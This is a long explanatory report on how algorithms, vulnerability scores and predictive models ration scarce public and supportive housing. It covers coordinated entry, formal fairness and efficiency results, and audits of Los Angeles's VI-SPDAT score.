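# Oversight and appeal of algorithms that allocate scarce public housing

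## How scarce public housing is allocated, and where oversight enters

Public housing is housing that a government body owns and lets below market rent to people who could not otherwise afford a home. Social housing, a wider term common in Europe, also includes homes that non-profit landlords, such as English housing associations, let on similar terms. Supportive housing combines housing with services. Its main American form, permanent supportive housing, gives a homeless person with a disability a subsidised apartment with no time limit and help such as mental health care. Tenants often pay about 30% of their income towards the rent.

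There are far too few of these homes. *Trump’s shift from 'Housing First' causing upheaval for homelessness programs* (ABC News, 2026) reported that nearly 750,000 people in the United States were homeless in 2025, while there were about 173,000 permanent supportive beds for chronically homeless people and 235,000 for other groups, including veterans. Most of those beds are already occupied, so a homeless person's chance of getting one depends on how many become free each year. That number is falling in Los Angeles, where moves from interim to permanent housing fell by 36% in a year, according to *2026 Homeless Count* (Quintana, 2026), while the number of homeless people rose.

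An allocation rule is the full set of steps, from eligibility to offer, that determines who gets the next vacant home. Public bodies increasingly use software for some of these steps, such as questionnaires that produce a score, models that predict harm, and programs that link records from different databases. Oversight concerns how officials should design these systems, who should check them, and what applicants can do about a wrong result, all of which depend a good deal on how homes are rationed.

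### Ways of rationing

The simplest rule is waiting time. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) describes first come, first served as common practice in American and Canadian homeless services before the present systems. A queue is easy to explain and check, but it favours people who heard about it early and can survive the wait. The London borough of Barnet told the London Assembly Housing Committee that lower-priority applicants for a home with four or more bedrooms may wait up to 33 years (*Barriers at every turn*, 2026).

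Officers often allocated housing at their discretion as well as by queue. Housing projects in Los Angeles traditionally filled a vacancy with either the next person in line or a client whom their own staff or partners already served, according to Abt Associates' *A Coordinated Entry System for Los Angeles* (2015). Under full discretion, a person's chances could depend largely on which caseworker they got, and Moses and Oliva point out in *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (2022) that nothing in the process checked that caseworker for bias.

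A lottery removes both the head start and the favouritism, but it ignores need. New York City uses one for newly built subsidised apartments. Each applicant gets a random number, and landlords process applications in numerical order.

Points schemes are meant to bring need back into the ranking of applicants. Each London borough writes its own allocation scheme. Some add up points for categories of need, often with extra points for time waited, and others sort applicants into priority bands. In January 2023, the Amsterdam region switched from a system based mainly on waiting time to one based on points. Applicants there earn points for each year of registration, each month of active searching, and certain hardships, such as a separation when there are children to house.

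A vulnerability score looks similar to a points scheme, but it is an estimate, from a questionnaire, of how much danger a person is in. A points scheme mostly rewards facts that an official can verify, such as an overcrowded flat or nine years on the register. The best-known American vulnerability score, the VI-SPDAT, has a maximum of 17 points. *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing* (Stern, 2024) reported that the threshold for priority for permanent supportive housing in Los Angeles was a score of 8.

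In a predictive model, the weights come from data. Developers pick an event to predict (the target) and use a statistical procedure to find which facts in past records were associated with it. An applicant can argue that a points scheme gives too little for a disabled child, because a council chose that number. In a predictive model, developers choose the target, but the statistical procedure sets the weights. London, Ontario, has such a model, which predicts who is likely to become chronically homeless. Toronto, under the same national directives, uses a triage questionnaire instead.

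### From a federal rule to a score

The United States moved from allocating housing by queue and discretion to allocating it by score within about five years, largely through regulation. In 2008 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made central intake and a standard assessment a condition of one demonstration programme. In 2012 it extended the requirement to every Continuum of Care, the local grouping of charities, agencies and landlords through which federal homelessness money flows. Under this system, called coordinated entry, one local process assesses homeless people and refers them to housing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) says the process must cover the whole area, be well advertised and easy to reach, and include "a comprehensive and standardized assessment tool". Louisiana Housing Corporation's *Continuum of Care Coordinated Entry* explains that housing projects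 with money from the main federal programmes may accept referrals only through this process, so people who don't get a referral have few other routes to housing.

HUD required a tool but did not specify one, so local bodies had to find their own. The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) appeared in 2013, when the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions merged two earlier questionnaires. It was free to download, and by 2015 communities in at least 39 states were using it. Los Angeles first tried coordinated entry in and around Skid Row, a downtown district, and adopted the VI-SPDAT there during the second of two 100-day campaigns. It kept the early records in a Google Docs database until there were too many to manage. OrgCode later explained that the questionnaire began as a survey for the "registry weeks" of a national rehousing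 campaign, and that no one at first thought of it as the basis for a whole community's coordinated entry.

In December 2020 OrgCode proposed to end its triage questionnaire. The announcement, *The Time Seems Right*, asked communities to keep using the tool for another year or two, since so many had built it into their databases and procedures that a sudden stop might halt them. In a follow-up message, OrgCode said that communities had used the tool to make decisions, though it was meant to come before a proper assessment, that few had taken up the improved third version, and that arguments about the tool had become a distraction from housing people. OrgCode also agreed with critics that it had never designed the questionnaire with racial or gender equity in view. By then several studies had reported racial disparities in the scores.

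Much of this account blames the users, and OrgCode has a point, since the tool's name includes the words "Decision Assistance". The firm also concedes that it may have been a mistake to give the tool away without requiring training. But training would probably not have been enough. An office with a federal duty to prioritise, far more applicants than apartments and a score for each applicant will tend to sort by score, whatever the manual advises.

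Replacing the VI-SPDAT also took longer than a year or two. The Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) shows that in January 2025 the tool was still the last component of San Diego's triage process, though only as one part of a larger assessment. The Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care's *Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement* (2025) introduced a replacement for most of Ohio's counties that May. These dates suggest that a faulty score may be hard to withdraw on short notice.

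The federal programme behind this allocation, Continuum of Care, is now in dispute. A court struck down HUD's first attempt, made in November 2025, to move money away from long-term housing, and a second attempt is being challenged, according to *Five Ways HUD’s Continuum of Care Funding Notices* (2026) by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the change.

### One applicant, four steps

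The four steps of coordinated entry are access, assessment, prioritisation and matching. Ruth, a hypothetical applicant, is 58, has a disabling heart condition and sleeps in her car.

A person enters the system when an outreach worker finds them, or when they call a hotline or walk into an office. The worker opens a record in the local homelessness database, and software may immediately check whether the person is already there under another spelling of their name. This record matching can fail in two ways. The program may merge the person's record with a stranger's, which adds the stranger's history to theirs, or it may fail to link two records that both belong to them, which leaves out part of their history. People who never meet an outreach worker or cannot manage an online form are even worse off, because nothing later in the process can pick up someone who has no record.

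At assessment, a worker asks Ruth the questions and the software adds up her answers. The addition is reliable, but the answers may not be, because the questions cover drug use, sexual trauma and violence, and Ruth may have met the worker only ten minutes earlier. Stern describes a Los Angeles man who had taken the VI-SPDAT at least twice and scored 6, too low for supportive housing. Debra Gatlin, who worked for the county's mental health department and had once been homeless herself, then went through it with him again slowly, after assuring him that his answers would not get him into trouble. He mentioned military service and other parts of his history that he had held back before, and scored 16, which gave him a choice of several homes. This is a single anecdote, but if a score can change by ten points on a 17-point scale, smaller errors could easily go unnoticed.

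Prioritisation ranks Ruth against everyone else or places her above or below a cut-off. A simple system sorts by score, while a predictive one may also use records from hospitals, jails or shelters. If Ruth stays away from hospitals because she fears the bill, a model that treats admissions as a sign of danger will count her lack of records as good health and place her too low. She is then a false negative, a person in need whom the system fails to identify.

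Matching connects a prioritised person to a particular home. Suppose an apartment reserved by its funder for chronically homeless people becomes available. To meet the federal definition, Ruth needs a disability and twelve months of homelessness, either unbroken or spread over at least four occasions in three years. A hospital stay of fewer than 90 days does not count as a break. Ruth has been homeless for thirteen months, including two in hospital, so she qualifies. But if a clerk recorded the hospital stay as an exit from homelessness, the software counts two spells of five or six months, filters her out and moves to the next name. Even after a correct match, the landlord can reject the applicant. The London committee heard from applicants who were turned down by the housing association after a council had told them to expect a home.

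### A rationed home is unlike a benefit

If an appeal moves Ruth from sixtieth place to first on the waiting list for public housing, the fifty-nine people ahead of her each drop a place, and the one who was about to get the apartment does not get it. That person has no part in Ruth's appeal and may never hear of it. Correcting a mistake in a pension or disability payment does not normally take anything from other claimants, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the payment and the money comes out of the budget. Officials also cannot easily repair a housing error once they have given the home away, since the tenant who now lives there did nothing wrong. The most they can usually offer is the next vacancy, which would otherwise go to another applicant.

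Under English law, councils must give "reasonable preference" to certain groups, including homeless people, people in overcrowded homes and people who need to move for medical reasons. This preference moves applicants up the waiting list but does not guarantee them a home. London had 341,421 households on its waiting lists in 2024-25, and a senior housing official in Islington told the committee that about 6% of households on the borough's register would get an offer in 2025. Even a flawless allocation rule would still leave about 94% without an offer. The hardship of those left waiting is therefore not in itself evidence of a faulty algorithm, but a fault is also easy to miss when so many people are disappointed.

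People who are refused a benefit usually get a letter with a date and a reason. Ruth gets no letter when she is filtered out of a match. She is still on the list and does not know that there was an apartment, so a right to appeal is of little use to her because she has no decision to challenge. In England, applicants have a right to ask whether a suitable home is likely to become available and how long they may wait, yet witnesses told the committee that people "do not know where they are on the list".

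### Specification, audit and appeal

People can influence such a system at three points: specification, audit and appeal. Specification means deciding, before the software handles real applicants, who is eligible, what should count as need, what a model should predict, which data go in, where the cut-off falls and who may depart from the result. An audit is a check of the system's rules, data, errors or effects by someone entitled to see them. In an appeal, a person challenges the handling of their own case, and someone with the power to change the decision hears the challenge.

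Ruth's hospital stay shows why appeals, audits and better specifications cannot replace one another. An appeal could correct her record if she found out about the error, but it would not help other people with the same wrong code. An auditor who compared hospital dates with exit dates could find all of these errors at once, though probably too late for the apartments already let. A better specification would have had the software apply the 90-day rule itself, but it would not have detected a date that a clerk had typed incorrectly.

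Human oversight is a person's duty and power to check, change or stop what a system decides. It requires both, and a worker who must sign off a list but may not alter it has only the duty. An override is a caseworker's departure from the system's ranking. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. It is a stricter test than a legal right of appeal, which can exist even where no one tells the applicant anything.

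Few housing systems have had thorough public inspections, and some of the fullest evidence on oversight comes from fraud-detection models and benefit systems in the Netherlands, Denmark and India, which do not allocate homes. This evidence covers how officials, courts and outsiders find and correct errors, but not who should be housed first. Errors in these systems are also easier to notice and correct than errors in housing allocation, because a family whose benefit stops knows that something has happened and can recover the money without taking it from another family.

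## Formal results on what an allocation rule should aim at

An auditor can check whether software follows its specification, but the check means little if officials have not decided what the allocation should achieve. Researchers in machine learning and operations research have written the main candidate aims as formulas, so anyone can apply each formula to the same applicants and see where the aims conflict.

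### Three aims

Suppose success means leaving homelessness and staying out of it for two years. For an applicant with recorded facts x, let p₀(x) be the chance of success without public housing and p₁(x) the chance with it. Even p₁(x) can be well below 1, since some tenants lose their homes again.

Officials who want to house the people at greatest risk rank applicants by the chance of failure without help:

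risk(x) = 1 − p₀(x)

A vulnerability score is an attempt at this ranking. Officials who want as many people as possible to leave homelessness rank by how much difference a home would make, which statisticians call the treatment effect:

gain(x) = p₁(x) − p₀(x)

The third aim concerns groups, such as racial groups. It has two versions. Allocation parity means that each group receives homes at the same rate, and outcome parity means that each group succeeds at the same rate, counting everyone in the group whether or not they got a home:

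P(home | group A) = P(home | group B)

P(success | group A) = P(success | group B)

No theorem can settle which of these aims to choose. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) points out that some agencies may want rules that do not worsen inequality, while others may prefer to give people equal chances. According to the paper, policymakers can choose between two concrete policies but find it very hard to state all their priorities in the abstract. In its method, officials therefore pick the policy they prefer from each of a small number of pairs, and their choices are used to recommend a policy.

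### Ten homes for a hundred people

Suppose 100 applicants are competing for ten homes. Sixty are in group A, where each applicant has a 0.5 chance of success without a home and 0.8 with one. The other forty are in group B, where the chances are 0.2 and 0.8. Group B is at greater risk and also gains more from a home (0.6 against 0.3), so all ten homes should go to B under either of the first two aims.

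Allocation parity gives six homes to A and four to B. In A, 54 people without homes at 0.5 and six housed people at 0.8 make 31.8 expected successes, a rate of 53%. In B, 36 people without homes at 0.2 and four housed people at 0.8 make 10.4, or 26%. The groups get homes at the same rate, but people in A are still about twice as likely to leave homelessness. Giving B all ten homes narrows the gap but still leaves A at 50% and B at 35%. Outcome parity would take twenty homes, all for B.

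Group C adds ten people whose chance of success is 0.10 without a home and 0.25 with one. They are at the highest risk, so a rule that puts risk first gives all ten homes to them and produces 1.5 extra successes. The same homes would have produced six extra successes in group B. Better data would not change this result, because the risk score is already perfectly accurate.

| Rule | Homes to A, B, C | Success in A | Success in B | Success in C | Extra successes |
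|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No homes | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Highest risk first | 0, 0, 10 | 50% | 20% | 25% | 1.5 |
| Equal chance for everyone | 5.5, 3.6, 0.9 on average | 53% | 25% | 11% | 4.0 |
| Largest gain first | 0, 10, 0 | 50% | 35% | 10% | 6.0 |

This seems to be a strong case for ranking by gain, but it depends on what counts as success. A home might keep someone in group C alive through two winters even if the tenancy then fails, and the table doesn't count that as a success. Officials who care about survival should include it in the outcome and recalculate the gains. They might also hold the respectable view that the worst-off have the first claim even when they gain least, though following it in this example produces 4.5 fewer successes.

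### Equal homes and equal outcomes

Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, proved that conflicts like the one between A and B are the normal case. With two groups, allocation parity and outcome parity can hold together only if

(average gain in B − average gain in A) × share of applicants housed = unaided success in A − unaided success in B

For the original 100 applicants, the bracket and the right-hand side are both 0.3, so the share must be 1. Both parities hold only when all 100 people get a home and no rationing is needed. If B gained less than 0.6, no number of homes would make both parities hold.

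Giving equal chances of a home to people with equal risk scores can still leave groups with unequal outcomes. Suppose a score is equally accurate for two groups and divides people into low risk, with a 0.8 chance of success unaided, and high risk, with a 0.2 chance. Two thirds of one group are at low risk but only one third of the other, so their unaided success rates are 60% and 40%. Even if officials house every high-risk person and nobody else, the gap closes only if a home raises a high-risk person's chance from 0.2 to at least 0.8. Jo and colleagues showed more generally that ranking people by a vulnerability score will usually leave groups with unequal outcomes, even if the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates match the real ones.

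Jo and colleagues proved that for any rule that uses risk alone, some rule that also uses gain leaves gaps that are no larger, and sometimes smaller. Adding other facts about applicants can narrow the gaps further, and using group membership directly narrows them most. A rule that uses group membership can even achieve outcome parity if each disadvantaged group's gain is at least as large as its initial shortfall. Group B meets this condition, with a gain of 0.6 and a shortfall of 0.3, though it would still need the twenty homes to reach parity. The bigger obstacle is that the law usually prohibits using race or sex in such decisions.

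These proofs treat the effect of a home as fixed. A housing agency might be able to raise p₁ for the group that does worse, for example with better support after people move in, but Jo and colleagues deliberately set that possibility aside. They also distinguish the home an office recommends from the home a person gets. Caseworkers in Los Angeles described Black applicants who received a recommendation but found no landlord willing to take them. An auditor who counted only referrals would find parity there despite this problem.

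### From an aim to a queue

A formula for gain does not yet tell a caseworker what to do on a Tuesday when one applicant walks in and no home is free. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, turned the aim into a working procedure for Los Angeles:

1. From past records, estimate each applicant's chance of success under every option. The options are no home, rapid rehousing (a short-term rent subsidy), and two kinds of permanent supportive housing.
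2. Work out how many places there are per applicant. In the records from 2015 to 2017, rapid rehousing could serve 14.2% of people and the two kinds of supportive housing 4.1% and 4.6%.
3. Give each option a price, in the same units as the chance of success, that keeps demand within supply. The price stands for the good that the home could have done for someone else. Having no home costs nothing.
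4. If policymakers want parity between groups, adjust for it. For allocation parity, raise or lower the prices for each group. For outcome parity, scale up the estimated chances of groups that are doing worse.
5. Put each new applicant in the queue for the option with the highest estimated chance minus price. When a home becomes free, offer it to the first person in its queue.

Suppose Ruth, the applicant who sleeps in her car, has an estimated chance of a good outcome of 0.35 with no home, 0.45 with rapid rehousing and 0.75 with supportive housing. If the rule subtracts 0.05 for rapid rehousing and 0.30 for supportive housing, the three options come to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, so she joins the queue for supportive housing. The office could tell her which queue she is in, how many people are ahead of her, and that nobody who arrives later will overtake her. It could not promise the last of these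 under a score ranking, because a needier newcomer would go ahead of her.

The method is much harder on the people it turns away. At those capacities, about 77% of applicants would join no queue, though they would at least have a dated decision that someone could challenge. Tang and colleagues did not estimate the effect of supportive housing for people with no recorded disability, because such people had rarely received it, so a missing record alone could leave Ruth without a queue or put her in the wrong one.

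Researchers tested the method on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. Success meant no new contact with a shelter or street outreach team within two years. The estimated success rate was 54.25% if nobody got a home, 59.46% under the allocations that Los Angeles actually made, and 62.53% under the new method, or about 500 more people leaving homelessness per year. The new method's improvement over giving out no homes is almost 60% larger than that of the actual allocations. This gain has not been observed. Nobody knows what would have happened to a person who received a different home, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes with a statistical model fitted to the same records.

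Fairness constraints barely lowered the success rate in this test. Requiring equal allocation rates by race lowered it by only 0.03 points, but also gave Black applicants fewer homes than they had received historically and fewer than any other version tested. Officials who equalize allocation rates to help a disadvantaged group should first check whether that group already receives homes at an above-average rate.

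Tang and colleagues also found little conflict between risk and gain. The correlation between an applicant's risk without a home and the estimated gain from the best available option was 93%. If that is right, Los Angeles has few people like group C, and the choice between the first two aims matters less there than the ten-home example suggests. But part of the correlation arises because both quantities are calculated from p₀. If the model underestimates someone's unaided chance, it overstates both their risk and their gain.

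In simulations, average waits stabilised at 18 days for rapid rehousing and 30 days for supportive housing, compared with historical averages of 213 to 373 days. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the method admits only about as many people to each queue as there are homes becoming available.

### What to predict

The discussion so far has taken two-year success as the target. In practice, the choice of target strongly affects who is served. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a model that predicts four events in the next twelve months if a person remains unhoused. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) lists them as a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and a stay in a shelter or contact with street outreach. The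 model measures risk, since it does not estimate how a home would change these outcomes.

The four events differ in frequency. In the records behind the updated model, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026) found further homelessness in about 32% of cases, frequent emergency visits in 23.9%, a jail booking in 15.6% and an inpatient stay in 12.1%. Inpatient stays count only if they were paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so a stay by someone without Medicaid is not counted, however ill they are. A jail booking depends on where police patrol as well as on what a person does. If the county replaced the jail booking with death within a year, a 60-year-old with heart failure would probably move up the list and a 25-year-old whom police often arrest would move down.

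A recent proposal from the same county uses a different target, the length of a shelter stay. The median stay there is about two weeks, but 20% of users account for 64% of the nights. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* (Díaz, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) argues that housing someone who would have left within weeks does little to reduce homelessness, so officials should identify likely long stayers on the day they arrive. Three of the paper's four authors work for the county.

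The model built by Díaz and colleagues draws on health, court, employment and housing records. Among all entrants, 12.5% go on to a long period of homelessness, compared with 31.3% of the tenth whom the model places at highest risk. Out of 1,000 entrants, the model would flag 100, of whom about 31 would become long stayers, and it would miss about 94 other long stayers. Its AUC is 0.70, which means that when a long stayer is compared with a short stayer, it ranks the short stayer as higher risk about three times in ten. Díaz and colleagues call this performance strong, and it is much better than that of the federal definition of chronic homelessness, which in their data identifies long stayers at nearly the same rate as no screening.

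The brief estimates that housing these people would prevent 2.4 times as many long stays per home as current practice. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, a summary of the same work by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, also reports a multiple of 2.4, but for shelter days, and it compares the high-risk group with the average shelter resident. Both figures are projections, and officials who quote them should say which comparison they mean.

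This target has an advantage if moving into a home brings almost anyone's shelter use close to zero. Housing the people with the longest expected stays then saves the most shelter nights, so ranking people by risk matches ranking them by gain. But the target leaves out homelessness outside shelters. Ruth sleeps in her car and never enters a shelter, so she has no stay for the model to predict.

### Better prediction or more capacity

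A public body with money to spend on allocation can buy a better model or it can serve more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with a single number, the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = extra worst-off people found by expanding capacity ÷ extra worst-off people found by improving prediction

When the ratio is above 1, a small increase in capacity finds more of the people in need than an equally small increase in accuracy, measured as R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, the ratio is provably at least 1 over most of the range where real systems operate, with R² between 0.15 and 0.85 and no more capacity than there are people in need. Improving accuracy helps more when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation.

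On German unemployment records covering 274,515 jobseekers, a sophisticated model reached an R² of only 0.15. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, and an office that wanted to reach three quarters of those cases would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. A decision tree with four levels of questions, small enough to print on one sheet of paper, identified only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the model did. Applicants who want to know why they were passed over may benefit more from a rule they can read than from the extra accuracy.

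Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count screenings and assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That assumption fits an outreach interview or a full housing assessment, so for these the result supports hiring more assessors before buying a better model. It doesn't fit the allocation of homes, because giving a home to the wrong person leaves one fewer for the people who should get it.

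*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) studies the allocation of the good itself and reaches a similar conclusion. If resources are very scarce and a model explains even a small part of the variation, expanding access improves welfare far more than improving prediction does. Intuitively, when help benefits nearly everyone, it is better to help two people than to search for the one who will benefit most. Improving prediction can still be the better investment if it costs much less than expanding access. In the ten-home example, an equal lottery among all 110 applicants would need about fifteen homes to match what ten do when they go to group B. Perfect targeting is therefore worth about five homes, and few models cost that much.

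Officials may not always need to rank individuals. In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compare individual predictions with a cruder rule that uses only averages for larger units such as neighbourhoods, schools or hospitals. They find that individual prediction does better only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. In housing, the cruder rule could mean offering homes to everyone in the worst-off encampment. Housing budgets are seldom high relative to need, so the result is relevant wherever need is concentrated in a few places. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the model to cases where officials have limited data, including when data is limited to protect privacy.

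Waiting for better information can also backfire. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) models a planner who observes people over time, and shows that predictions for individuals can become more accurate while the overall ranking gets worse, partly because of inequality.

### What the formulas take for granted

In the ten-home example, we know that a home raises group B's chance from 0.2 to 0.8. A real office knows at most what happened to the people it housed and to the people it didn't. To estimate the gain from these records, Tang and colleagues assume that the questionnaire and the database contain everything relevant that caseworkers used when deciding who got what. They consider this reasonable because the questionnaire covers so many sources of vulnerability. But caseworkers also notice things that aren't on any form. If they favoured clients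 who seemed able to manage a tenancy, and did not write that down, the estimated benefit of a home would include success that was partly due to the client.

The records are also flawed. Tang and colleagues found that the move-in dates for supportive housing were often too early, because caseworkers entered an expected date and never corrected it. Some tenants therefore appeared to have returned to the streets when they had not yet moved in. The researchers added 100 days to every such date, which is sensible but must still be wrong for many individuals. They also count anyone who disappears from the records as a success, including people who died or left the county.

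All the theorems above also assume that people answer honestly: they treat x as a fixed set of facts. But once applicants and caseworkers learn which answers lead to a home, some will adjust their answers, and a model trained on the old answers will rank new applicants badly.

### The case for lotteries and waiting time

A lottery needs no estimate of anyone's gain and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. In the table it produces 4.0 extra successes, compared with 6.0 from perfect targeting and 1.5 from putting the people at highest risk first. So a public body that ranks on risk without knowing how risk relates to gain cannot assume that it is doing better than a lottery would.

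Any allocation rule needs a way to break ties. Group B has forty people with identical prospects and there are ten homes, so even a perfect formula must turn away thirty people who need a home as much as the ten who get one. Tang and colleagues assume that gains vary continuously, which makes exact ties extremely rare. With real estimates, a difference in the third decimal place is mostly noise, and it seems more honest to draw lots among people whose estimates are too close to distinguish reliably.

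The main objection to a lottery is that similar people get different results. Tang and colleagues want applicants with the same characteristics to receive the same type of home, so that officials can explain each decision. But their own method puts such applicants in the same queue and serves them in order of arrival, which also depends partly on luck. A lottery gives these applicants the same chance and makes the role of luck explicit.

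Waiting time is easy to check, but how well it works depends on how officials measure it. Díaz and colleagues object to ranking by time spent homeless, because help arrives after much of the damage is done and a person who stays on a friend's couch for a month may lose their place. Ranking by time since registration does not penalise people for such stays.

Lotteries also produce the evidence that the formulas lack about how much people gain from housing. They can do this without denying anyone housing for the sake of an experiment, which Tang and colleagues consider unethical. When forty equally placed people compete for ten homes, thirty will go without under any rule. If officials draw the ten at random, the two groups will differ only by chance, and comparing them two years later will give an estimate of the gain that does not depend on details caseworkers failed to record.

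## Statistical audits of a housing score: Los Angeles

Los Angeles used the VI-SPDAT for about a decade to decide who should get supportive housing, and it is one of the few housing scores that outsiders have examined closely. In 2023 a newsroom compared scores by race, and a university team compared them with what later happened to the applicants. Both found that the score favoured White applicants. Working out how to correct the score, and whether a correction would change who got a home, proved harder. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which the city and county created together in 1993, ran the system at the time.

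### From a ranking to a threshold

The VI-SPDAT gives each adult a score from 0 to 17. OrgCode recommended considering supportive housing for anyone with 8 or more, a short-term rent subsidy for anyone with 4 to 7, and support services alone for the rest. Far more people scored 8 or more than there were homes available, so the staff who filled vacancies, known as matchers, started with the highest scores. "We filter our 17s, our 16s, and 15s," one matcher said in The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*. If the person with the highest score did not meet a building's conditions, such as being a veteran or over 65, the matcher moved on to the next person.

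In the summer of 2023 the score stopped being the main factor. Under *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), an adult had to meet three conditions before a matcher could consider them:

- They had to score at least 8, or staff had to put them forward in case conferencing, a meeting at which agencies discuss individual clients.
- They had to be enrolled in a programme that offered outreach, interim housing or help with finding a home. The contact details in the database were often unreliable, and programme staff could reach people more easily.
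- They had to have valid identification and proof of their social security number in the database. Matchers could waive this only if the home did not require documents or if nobody else in the county had them ready.

People who met these conditions were then ranked by "length of time homeless and/or length of time enrolled", unless case conferencing changed the order. A score of 17 gave a person no higher priority than a score of 8.

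The words "and/or" leave it unclear how to rank people with the same score. Suppose Ruth has been homeless for thirteen months but joined an outreach programme only two months ago, while a man with the same score has been homeless for eight months and enrolled for six. Ruth goes first if time homeless decides, but the man does if time enrolled decides, and a case conference could choose either of them. An auditor would find it hard to tell a correct match from a mistake, and Ruth could not prove that anyone had skipped her.

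Staff then matched people to housing in two ways. A matcher offered each vacancy in an existing building, and each rent subsidy that a tenant could use elsewhere, to one person. For a new building, staff notified twice as many people as there were units, such as 100 people for 50 apartments, and the property handled their applications in order of arrival. Applying quickly therefore mattered a lot, which presumably helped people with a charged phone and an attentive caseworker. Anyone the property approved after it was full joined its waiting list.

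In 2023, matchers at local non-profits did some of this work. By 2026, LAHSA had a central team of 39 people for it, and no other body in the region did it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A single team should be easier to audit than many separate offices, but its mistakes affect the whole region.

### An audit from public records

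The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, used public records requests to obtain the results of more than 130,000 surveys going back to 2016. In every year, White people were more likely than Black people to be in the highest-need group. In 2021, 39% of White adults aged 25 or over were in that group, compared with 35% of Latino adults and 33% of Black adults. People under 25 answered a different version of the questionnaire, and the gaps were much larger. In this age group, 67% of White applicants were in the highest-need group, compared with 56% of Latino applicants and 46% of Black applicants.

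These figures do not prove that the score was wrong, because an accurate score would produce the same pattern if White applicants really were in more danger. To rule that out, an auditor needs to know what happened to people afterwards, which the records The Markup obtained did not include. The records also did not show who got a home through the score, because LAHSA counted people as permanently housed even if they had found a place on their own. Black people were slightly overrepresented in LAHSA's permanent housing in 2018, despite their lower scores.

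The reporting suggests how a low score could come about. Chantel Jones, a Black woman who lived in a Skid Row shelter for most of four years, scored too low for housing and kept asking her case manager why, but he didn't know. A later case manager, whom she trusted more, went through the survey again, and this time Jones talked about her drinking and her mental health. Her score rose, and about a year later she moved into a studio apartment. People who thought their score was too low could ask for a new survey, but case managers were instructed "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS," and people had to know they had a score before they could question it.

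Other errors inflated scores. A matcher described case managers who were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". A client's score could therefore depend on how much they trusted the person filling out the form and how willing that person was to exaggerate the answers.

The city council quickly and unanimously approved a motion that cited the investigation and directed LAHSA to produce a plan for a fairer system by April 2023. A year after its first report, The Markup found that LAHSA had changed the matching rule but still had not delivered the plan. The change made the racial gap irrelevant among people well above 8 points, but it made no difference for someone who scored 7 because they did not trust the interviewer.

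### Comparing scores with later harm

The university audit began in 2020, after a committee on Black homelessness raised concerns about bias. Rice, Milburn, Vayanos and colleagues, mostly from two universities in Los Angeles, reported the results in *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), usually known as CESTTRR. They had 71,747 VI-SPDAT assessments of 54,543 people, made between July 2015 and October 2018. They could link these to records from county hospitals, mental health services, the sheriff, the probation service and the coroner.

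The team first had to decide what a vulnerability score ought to predict. It put several options to a community advisory board, most of whose members had been homeless themselves, and to a planning group of agencies and funders. Death was one option, but the available records covered only some deaths, and the people in them were much more likely to be White than the applicants were. The groups settled on an "adverse event", meaning that at least one of these things happened within two years of the assessment:

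- an emergency visit or inpatient stay at a facility of the county health department
- a crisis stay at a facility of the county mental health department
- a booking by the sheriff, or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder by either department
- a death that the coroner recorded

The target is yes or no, so a person who went to an emergency room once counts the same as a person who died.

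If permanent housing kept someone out of hospital, a model trained on the raw records would underestimate the risk for similar people and rank them too low. This error would have hurt Black participants most, because they had received permanent housing at higher rates. To correct for it, the researchers replaced housed people's outcomes, from the time they got help, with estimates based on similar people in the same part of the county who had received none. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that housing had no effect, and again assuming that it had a large one.

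The researchers built the new scoring on 47,349 of the assessments and set aside the other 24,398 until the final test in August 2022. A model can fit accidental patterns in the records used to build it, so only a test on other records can show whether it works more generally.

In the final test, the VI-SPDAT had an AUC of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Reweighting the same questions raised the AUC to at most 0.64, and the final version, adjusted for racial equity, reached 0.60. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores under the final version, 57% later had an adverse event, compared with 49% under the VI-SPDAT.

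Rice and colleagues describe the change from 0.54 to 0.60 as an 11% increase in accuracy. It is equally correct to say that the margin over guessing grew to two and a half times its earlier size, from 0.04 to 0.10. The new tool is a real improvement on a very weak one, but it still ranks about four in ten pairs in the wrong order.

### How often a score misses people

An AUC does not show whether a score fails some groups more than others. For this the audit used the generalised false negative rate:

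GFNR = E[1 − p | Y = 1]

Here Y = 1 means that the person had an adverse event, and p is the risk, between 0 and 1, that the score predicted for them. The formula averages 1 − p over everyone in a group who had an adverse event.

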